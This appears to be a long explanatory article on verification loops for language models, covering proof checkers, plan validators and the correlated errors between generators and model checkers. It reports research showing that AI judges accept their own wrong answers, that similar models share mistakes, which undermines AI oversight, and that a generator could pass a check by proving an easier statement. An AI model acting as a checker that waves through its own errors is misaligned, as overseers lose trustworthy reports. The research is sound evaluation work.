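When ESBMC disproves a statement, it can return a counterexample, a set of values for which the statement fails. Pirzada and colleagues found that adding counterexamples to the prompt did not improve performance and often reduced it, especially for smaller models, though they give no figures. They attribute this to counterexamples making the prompt longer while adding little to the disproved store. In the example above, the store would contain "y = 0", while a counterexample might show a run in which y starts at 57. The model would have to infer that 57 has no special importance.

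The explanation is plausible and fits Verma's finding that small models gained nothing from seeing actual test output. According to the paper, a second version of VerIbMC, which explored several styles of reasoning, did include counterexamples in its prompts. It solved fewer programs in nine of ten comparisons, but it differed in too many other ways to attribute the worse results to the counterexamples.

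A report might be more useful if it showed where the model's reasoning went wrong. Pirzada and colleagues describe another tool, LORIS, which has the model write a step-by-step argument for its invariant and then reports which step fails.

### A loop around Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. A typical loop works like this:

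1. A person or a model writes the statement in Lean, with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof belongs.
2. The generator replaces the placeholder with a proof.
3. Lean checks the file and returns any errors, which serve as the violation report.
4. The generator revises the proof until Lean accepts it without placeholders or new axioms.
5. A program confirms that the proved statement is identical to the original one, so the generator can't pass by proving something easier.

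*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for dividing the work of long proofs among agents. An agent can prove a theorem by assuming smaller results, called lemmas, that nobody has proved yet. Each lemma then becomes a separate task that any agent can take on. An agent can also prove that a lemma is false, which saves others from searching for a proof that doesn't exist.

### The Fermat proof

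Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to prioritise.

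The final proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the run, people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. The agents built on existing Lean libraries and on parts of a project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that the result shows nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

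Some revisions were mundane. One file failed with "Ambiguous term" errors. Claude worked out that two objects in the library were both called Gamma and fixed the errors by writing out the full name.

Errors in the lemmas were more serious. Lean never accepts a proof of a false lemma, but its error messages don't show that the lemma is false, so a loop could use up its budget trying to prove one. The agents therefore usually reviewed each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case the reviewer had only reasoned about. Mistakes in these reviews could waste work, but they couldn't put a false theorem into the proof.

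This achievement did not depend on the loop alone. The model was an internal one, roughly as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, and it generated about six billion tokens. Lean's feedback was also evidently not enough without coordination between the agents. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which kept a map of the theorems and their dependencies.

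### Checking the finished proof

Prove2Me had checked each theorem separately, assuming the lemmas it used, which could miss a circular argument in which two lemmas depend on each other. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single project. That build would have failed if the proof had used any axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Another program confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version and replayed the whole proof through the kernel. An independently written kernel also accepted the proof.

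A second kernel is a sensible precaution because proof checkers can have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a flaw in Lean's native evaluation, an optional feature that runs compiled code. The flaw made it possible to prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. Lean's developers fixed it within five days. Proofs that use native evaluation depend on an extra axiom, so the Fermat proof could not have relied on that feature.

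### What people still have to confirm

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone formalising Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally requires n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets that condition, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. For example, dividing by zero gives zero instead of an error.

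The statement of Fermat's theorem is easy to check because it is one line of elementary arithmetic. The project also derives the version already in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. Readers who care only about that theorem don't need to inspect the thousands of intermediate statements, but anyone who wants to reuse those statements does. The results named after Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell cover only the special cases required for this proof, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

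Research mathematics is often harder to audit because a short statement can depend on many definitions. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the intended mathematics. On Prove2Me, a person therefore has to confirm the main goal, its definitions and the most important lemmas before agents start work. To help people who don't read Lean, an agent that has not seen the original text translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the original. In one case, the translation made clear that the formal statement also covered n = 0. Translations can contain mistakes too, so it is still worth having someone who reads Lean check the formal statement of an important theorem.

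Lean also doesn't check qualities that nobody specified as constraints, such as how much code is duplicated or how easy it is to maintain. About a fifth of the lines in the Fermat proof files are copies of declarations found elsewhere in the project, and 19% of the files needed individual repair after an update to Lean and Mathlib.

### Olympiad proofs with a model judge

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, avoided formal language altogether. They worked on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition that requires full written proofs. The same model wrote and judged the solutions:

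1. The model writes a solution, following a prompt that demands rigour and forbids guessing.
2. It reviews and improves its own work.
3. Under a different prompt, it checks the solution line by line and reports critical errors and gaps in the justification.
4. Optionally, it reviews this report and removes unfounded complaints.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five separate checks, and gives up if serious faults persist.

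The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models. The paper calls this 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%. For comparison, Huang and Yang cite an evaluation by MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions. In that evaluation, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose one for human graders:

| Model | Best of 32 | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 |
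| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 |

The difference is large, but it doesn't measure the benefit of revising. Huang and Yang ran the pipeline repeatedly to get a correct solution and don't state how many runs each problem took. Step 2 also gives the model more time to reason before any check, and they say Gemini's first call nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens.

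MathArena itself later ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition. The pipeline scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. This is better evidence that the whole pipeline works, although the pipeline again used far more computation than the baseline.

The five-check rule is strict if the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge that misses a fatal error 20% of the time would miss it in all five checks only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). The rule also rejects more correct proofs than a single check would. A judge that wrongly rejects a correct proof 10% of the time would pass it on all five checks only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Huang and Yang describe their judge as quite reliable but did not measure its error rates.

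Unlike Lean, an informal judge works from the original problem, so nobody has to translate the statement and risk changing its meaning. The resulting proof is also readable. But the judge is a model, and its acceptance doesn't guarantee that the proof is correct, so people still have to check the argument as well as the statement.

### Repairing plans

In planning, the checker is exact, but the problem often starts as ordinary prose. The plan validator VAL works through the actions in order, checks that each one is allowed at that point, and tests whether the plan reaches the goal. It can't check whether the formal problem is the one the user intended. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) has a model write the formal problem, so it compares accepted problems with reference versions after the run.

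Feedback based on VAL can accompany large gains. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined it with a plain-language prompt and a program that infers which goal a plan is pursuing. Over up to five rounds, GPT-4o's success on Blocksworld block-stacking problems rose from 35.5% to 69.5%. A second table gives a different starting score of 53.3%, which rose to 55.0% with the new prompt and then to 69.5% with feedback. On Mystery Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 43.3% to 65.5%. Without a resampling control, we can't tell how much the feedback mattered. If all the Mystery Blocksworld problems were equally hard, a single fresh attempt after each failure would have raised DeepSeek-R1's success to 68%.

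Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, reports a less encouraging result, because the main gain came from training. After training on plans that VAL had accepted, Qwen3-14B went from 1 to 57 valid plans on 80 Blocksworld problems, with one answer per problem and no feedback. Salas collected the training plans by sampling repeatedly and checking each attempt with VAL. With its reasoning switched on, the model solved 13 of 32 problems at the first attempt and 24 within eight independent attempts.

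The study also shows that an exact checker can fail for ordinary technical reasons. In one evaluation, VAL could not load a file it needed, and the surrounding program recorded the crashes as rejected plans. Salas withdrew those results and rescored the saved answers. A loop should treat a crashed checker as an error, not as a violation for the generator to fix.

Salas tested feedback separately, on invented workflow-scheduling tasks with a purpose-built checker instead of VAL. Qwen3-14B had up to 32 attempts to repair each of 32 faulty plans:

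| Feedback | Plans repaired | Repaired at first attempt | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice of failure | 12 | 8 | 678 |
| Exact errors in the original plan | 16 | 10 | 591 |
| Exact errors, updated after each attempt | 16 | 11 | 539 |

Exact errors led to four more repairs than the general notice, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Updating the report after each attempt saved some calls but did not lead to more repaired plans. In a smaller test, another model, Phi-4, repaired 3 of 15 plans when given exact errors and none when given a general request to retry, but all three repairs involved the same kind of fault. Salas concludes that exact feedback can occasionally help a model fix a nearly valid plan but does not reliably lead it to a valid one.

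## Checkers that make the same mistakes as the generator

A model that gives a wrong answer because it misread the question may misread it in the same way when it checks the answer. Its errors as generator and as checker are then correlated, meaning that they occur on the same cases more often than they would if they were independent. Two different models can also share mistakes, as can a model and a set of tests. Shared errors matter a great deal in a loop because it returns a wrong draft as finished only when the generator and the checker both fail.

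### What average accuracy hides

The earlier formula for precision takes a simpler form with two standard rates: TPR (true positive rate), the share of correct drafts that the checker accepts, and FPR (false positive rate), another name for the false acceptance rate. If p is the generator's accuracy,

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

Suppose p is 0.5 and TPR is 0.9. Of 100 drafts, 50 are correct and the checker accepts 45 of them. If FPR is 0.1, it also accepts 5 wrong drafts, so precision is 45/50, or 90%. If FPR is 0.4, it accepts 20 wrong drafts, and precision drops to 45/65, or 69%.

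The same checker can have both values of FPR. For example, a test set might contain equal numbers of wrong drafts from ten models, one of which is the generator in the loop. If the checker accepts 40% of the generator's wrong drafts and 10% of those from each of the other nine models, its average FPR is 13%. The builder would then expect a precision of 87% but get 69%.

Overall accuracy can mislead even more. If the generator is right 90% of the time, a checker that accepts everything is 90% accurate and catches no errors. The formula is easier to interpret in odds:

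odds that an accepted draft is correct = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR.

The ratio TPR/FPR therefore measures how much the check contributes. It is 9 in the first example and 2.25 in the second. A ratio of 1 means acceptance provides no information.

### Asking for several approvals

Requiring a checker to approve a draft three times helps less if it tends to repeat its mistakes. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong drafts and its three verdicts are independent, only 0.1³, or 0.1%, of wrong drafts pass all three checks. If the same wrong drafts pass every time, the rate stays at 10% regardless of the number of checks. Most real cases lie in between. For example, if 8% of wrong drafts always pass and each of the others has an independent 2.2% chance of passing each check, about 10% of wrong drafts pass one check and about 8% pass all three.

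For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If the checkers accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

If two checkers each have an error rate of 10%, both are wrong on 1% of cases when their errors are independent, 3.7% when the correlation is 0.3, and 10% when it is 1. This share can never exceed the lower of the two error rates. In Gorbett and colleagues' example, the error rates are 10% and 5%, so the shared error can range from 0.5% to 5% without any change in either checker's accuracy, as long as the errors are not negatively correlated.

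Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much agreement among real models is worth. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, n judges are worth about

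n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, so on 29 items all nine gave the same wrong answer. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and a model that sides with a large human minority has not necessarily made a mistake, but that doesn't explain why the models so often took the same side. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 independent votes.

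### The limit on resampling

Resampling until a checker accepts an output gives the checker many chances to accept a wrong one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this problem in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the benchmarks' standard unit tests as the checker, and much larger test sets to determine which accepted programs were correct.

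With unlimited attempts, a model eventually passes the standard tests on almost any task, but the accepted program can still be wrong. Accuracy therefore levels off at the tests' precision, which is the share of the model's passing programs that are correct. Weaker models had both lower accuracy and lower precision. Even with unlimited attempts, several of them would be less accurate than GPT-4o was with one.

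More attempts also made false acceptances more common, which seems odd because every draft is independent of the last. The explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% of drafts correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. The tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones:

| Outcome | One attempt | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program accepted | 50% | 76% |
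| Wrong program accepted | 5% | 24% |
| Nothing accepted | 45% | 0% |

Precision falls from 91% to 76%. The easy tasks finish early, and on the hard ones the loop keeps generating programs until one passes, and that program is nearly as likely to be wrong as correct. If a wrong program does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the user is better off with a single attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same trade-off in their data. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computation was free. For reasons they could not identify, false acceptances rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models.

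People wrote these unit tests, so shared training between generator and checker cannot explain the result. The errors coincide because some tasks have awkward cases that the model mishandles and the tests omit. In one example, a program that had to return the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers. The standard tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. Stroebl and colleagues leave open what happens when a model writes the tests but suspect the problem would get worse.

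### Verifier gain across 37 models

If the checker is a model, its false acceptance rate may depend on how closely it resembles the generator. The broadest test of this is by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They used 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from seven families, counting a model before and after its final training as members of different families. The nine benchmarks covered:

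- logic and calculation: 3SAT (finding values that make a logical formula true), Sudoku and matrix multiplication
- mathematics: GSM8K and AIME
- knowledge and common sense: CSQA, GPQA and two parts of MMLU

Each model solved the problems, and models then judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. Lu and colleagues summarise the result as verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − the generator's accuracy.

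In the worked examples above, the gain is 40 points with an FPR of 0.1 and 19 points with an FPR of 0.4. This gain is meant to predict the improvement from unlimited checked resampling. In a test on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts, the predicted and actual gains agreed more closely as the number of attempts grew.

The measure is probably better at ranking pairs than at predicting the size of the improvement, because it assumes that all problems are equally hard. In the example with easy and hard tasks, accuracy is 50% and precision on single drafts is 91%, so the verifier gain is 41 points, but unlimited attempts would raise accuracy by only 26 points.

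Gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions, larger when it checked solutions from other models in its family, and usually largest when it checked solutions from other families. Models that solved more problems were more accurate checkers overall, but they accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions written by themselves or by models in the same family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Choosing a checker by average accuracy could therefore result in one that accepts an unusually large share of the generator's wrong solutions.

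Lu and colleagues measured similarity directly by converting the solutions of 12 models into numerical summaries of their content and comparing them. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more alike. For pairs from different model families, verifier gain also fell significantly as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

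Part of this pattern may come from problem difficulty rather than shared habits. Two strong models tend to write similar solutions because both are usually right, and their few errors are on hard problems, where any checker would struggle. A strong generator also leaves less room for improvement, since a model with 90% accuracy can gain at most 10 percentage points. A bias towards familiar reasoning could still contribute, but a correlation with similarity can't distinguish between these three explanations.

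The final stage of training, which teaches models to reason, widened the difference between checking oneself and checking others. It raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy in solving problems by 35.4% on average. Afterward, the models accepted more of their own wrong solutions, and their checks produced smaller gains on their own work but substantially larger gains on solutions from other model families. One likely reason is that these models already check their work while solving, so a separate check by the same model repeats what it has done. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek ones, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

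Gains also varied by task, and were higher for Sudoku, 3SAT and the two mathematics benchmarks than for factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku takes a few simple comparisons, whereas checking a fact about chemistry requires information that a copy of the generator will lack if the generator lacked it.

### Accepting one's own mistakes

A checker can accept many of its own errors because it accepts almost everything. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed a study to distinguish this from other explanations. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, then judged whether their own answers were correct. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers and a slightly higher share of the correct ones. These rates imply that an acceptance raised the chance that an answer was correct only from about 41% to roughly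 45%.

The researchers then gave every wrong answer from all six models to all six checkers, in a fresh conversation and without saying which model had written it. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. A statistical model that adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's mistakes were then estimated an odds ratio, the odds that a checker accepts its own wrong answer divided by the odds that it accepts another model's.

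A second, smaller experiment used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. It measured how much more often each checker accepted its own answers than other models' answers:

| Model | Odds ratio for own wrong answers (95% interval) | Extra acceptance, wrong answers | Extra acceptance, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 13.0 points | 14.0 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 36.0 points | 10.0 points |
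| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 18.1 points | 8.1 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 14.0 points | 13.1 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 5.8 points | 12.9 points |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 18.7 points | 4.8 points |

All six models were clearly more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. If a checker accepts half of the other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means that it accepts 70% of its own, and 8.53 means that it accepts 90%.

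It is less certain that the bias is specific to mistakes. On average, the preference for a model's own answers was 7.1 points stronger when the answers were wrong (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0), and Jin and colleagues conclude that general self-preference cannot fully explain the effect. But the difference falls to 3.3 points without Gemma-4, and for MedGemma, which has the highest odds ratio, the preference was about the same for correct and wrong answers. Some of these models may favor their own answers whether or not they are correct. Such a general preference still passes more wrong answers to the user, but it also reduces false rejections.

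Two further tests suggest why the checks were so weak. When the researchers replaced an image with a similar one from the same dataset, 66% of the false acceptances remained, as did 70% of the correct ones, so the verdicts depended only weakly on the image. The replacement may sometimes have shown the same condition, which would justify an unchanged verdict. The researchers also asked models to answer again without seeing their earlier wrong answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it, so seeing the proposed answer was not the main problem.

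In a loop, these false acceptances prevented correction. After five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had passed the check. Only 1.5% to 5.9% had become correct. Average accuracy over all answers fell from 41.2% to 38.6% because revisions also made some correct answers wrong. The models had at most about eight billion parameters. Medical images are also an especially hard case, with false acceptance 22 to 34 percentage points higher than on general images for five models.

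### Checking proofs at the frontier of 2025

Larger models are better checkers, but many still miss most errors when the material is hard enough. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained an error, lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier mistake, and they graded 58% of the steps as correct.

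The researchers then had 29 models grade the same steps. They published two averages of each model's success rates on correct and wrong steps. Working back from those averages gives the acceptance rates for five of the models, and the precision formula gives the last column:

| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 85% |
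| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% | 60% |

Accepting every step would have given a precision of 58%, so approval from Llama 3.3 70B was almost no evidence that a step was correct. It accepted 98% of the correct steps, however, so it would have scored very well on a test set with few errors. The weaker checkers tended to miss gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equation for a single value and then treated it as true everywhere, and another model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step.

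With gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning setting, a majority vote over up to 16 verdicts was no better than a single verdict, as would be expected if its errors were correlated. Longer reasoning, however, raised the harmonic mean of the model's two success rates from 59.7 to 70.9.

The evidence on self-checking is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the fewest errors in Gemini's proofs, so Gemini may have missed its own errors because they were harder to spot, not because it favoured its own work. All three checkers, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, found Claude's mistakes the easiest to catch. Such comparisons are weak evidence about self-preference without the kind of adjustment that Jin and colleagues made.

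Pandit and colleagues also found that, for most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this to suggest that checking a proof is easier than writing one. But a checker that accepts every step judges exactly as many steps correctly as the generator wrote correctly, so catching only a few errors is enough to do better.

### Why another model may share the mistake

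Replacing the checker with a different model helps only if the two err on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, mostly through answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the wrong answers matched:

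| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

This figure directly affects a checker that solves the problem itself and compares answers. Suppose the checker is wrong on half of the questions the generator gets wrong. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the checker accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers. If they matched only by chance, it would accept 17%. When the generator is right half the time (p = 0.5) and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers (TPR = 0.9), precision is 75% in the first case and 84% in the second.

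When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or, on HuggingFace, had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even after adjusting for those factors. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised agreement by about 5.5 points, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a company. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

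Random guessing sets a low baseline for how often two models choose the same wrong answer, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Errors in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share mistakes. These effects probably account for some of the agreement, including part of its rise with accuracy. Tempting options are still a problem for a loop, because the checker will miss the generator's error if both choose the same wrong option.

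This agreement also distorts evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, with its answers replacing the answer key, weaker models received inflated scores, especially those from the judge's company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in judges that grade written answers. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order.

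Goel and colleagues wanted to know whether judges prefer models like themselves or simply models that are more often right. Two accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A similarity score of 0 means that two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy, and 1 means that they always give the same answer. Observed agreement takes account of the probabilities each model gives to all the options, and two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation, adjusted for the judged model's accuracy, was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.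 Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so the problem may not disappear with better models.

How much a less similar checker helps is still uncertain. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. They used simple classifiers to judge from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one kind of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind, that share was slightly higher across families. Using different families made little difference because about half of the shared errors came from the product of the two error rates, which lower correlation does not change.

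This result is less optimistic than that of Lu and colleagues, but Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims, while Lu and colleagues had one model judge a solution that another had written. A written solution can persuade a checker that reasons in the same way, and Gorbett and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated in that setting. Both findings are consistent with the precision formula, because a dissimilar checker with a high FPR is no better than a similar one with the same rate.

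### Correcting oneself without outside help

The most extreme case is a model that checks its own output without outside feedback, which Huang and colleagues tested in 2023. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but their programs used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key in the same way, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5% for GPT-4 and from 75.9% to 84.3% for GPT-3.5.

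The models in those experiments also rejected correct answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, but when it changed its answer, it replaced correct answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. In the study by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 also rejected correct graph colourings. The wording of the feedback prompt strongly affects the results. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% in one round when the prompt told it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. A model that accepts nearly all its errors under one prompt may therefore reject many of its correct answers under another.

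Nobody had trained these models to judge their own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models to do so. During training, each model solved mathematics problems, and a program compared its answers with the reference answers. The model then saw a problem with one of its own answers and earned a reward for correctly judging whether the answer was right. Half of the examples were correct and half were wrong, so accepting every answer would have earned the reward only half the time. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models in the usual way, with rewards for correct solutions.

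They tested checking on solutions from another model, and solving on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Checking: untrained | Checking: trained to solve | Checking: trained to check | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

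Training to check improved checking in all three models. The models trained to check also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve, and they used fewer tokens. The 7B model needed only about a quarter as many. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not teach a model to check. The results for the two smaller models clearly support this, but the 7B model improved almost as much at checking when it was trained to solve.

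The result shows that poor self-checking is at least partly a matter of training. It does not contradict the findings of Huang and colleagues, because the reference answers supplied outside information during training. How far this training reduces correlated errors is harder to judge, because the checking scores in the table are for another model's solutions and do not separate false acceptances from false rejections. Chen and colleagues also report that the models became better at judging their own answers, but the training data left out every problem for which all the sampled answers were wrong. The generator fails consistently on those problems, so they are where a loop most needs a checker that does not make the same mistake.

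## Making the check more independent and auditing it

A checker is more likely to catch the generator's mistakes if its verdict depends on something the generator did not supply. The table lists five ways to arrange this, strongest first. The order is based on how little of the generator's judgement the checker reuses, not on a direct comparison, and a careful reader can still catch more mistakes than a set of tests that covers little.

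| Change | Main cost | Shared errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Run the draft through tests, a solver or a proof checker | someone has to write the tests or the formal statement | cases that the draft and the tests both overlook |
| Compare the draft with outside evidence | finding a source and keeping it current | mistakes in a source that the generator also used |
| Use a model from another family | a second supplier, and often a higher price per call | common misconceptions and hard cases |
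| Use the same model in a fresh context | reading the request and draft again | whatever the model doesn't know or habitually gets wrong |
| Hide the generator's reasoning | the checker has to work out more for itself | the same gaps in knowledge, plus faults visible only in the reasoning |

A misreading of the request can go undetected in all five. If the kettle's constraint list bans only the words "saves energy", a second model or a fresh conversation that works from the list will repeat the mistake.

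### Execution and outside evidence

Running a program shows what it does on the tested inputs, so the check doesn't rely on an opinion about its behavior. The tests are more independent if someone writes them from the original request before seeing a draft, because a draft influences which cases seem worth testing. They also need deliberate boundary cases, because random tests can easily miss rare failures. A program that fails on 419 of every million random inputs would pass 200 random tests 92% of the time.

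When there is nothing to run, the checker can compare the draft with a source, for example by checking the kettle's price against the product sheet. This helps with facts that both models might misremember, but not if the generator used the same sheet and the sheet is out of date.

The shop could also give each finished notice to a model that has seen neither the request nor the constraint list, and have it list what the notice promises. Prove2Me's agents do something similar when they translate formal statements back into ordinary mathematics. Comparing the model's list with the original request takes a few minutes and is one of the few checks that can reveal a misreading of the request.

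### Separate authors, same mistakes

Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on each output. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities, told not to discuss the work, wrote programs that decide whether radar reflections justify launching an interceptor missile.

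Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. All 27 were right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them, although independence predicts 0.3 joint failures for that pair.

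Some of the shared mistakes were errors in geometry. To test whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not reject N-version programming. Some supporters of the method disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

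*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common fault was calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the first circle is much larger. Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

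Voting still reduced the mean number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 across all possible groups of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. But the 95th percentile barely moved, from 429 to 419. Voting apparently prevented failures peculiar to one program but not those that many programs shared.

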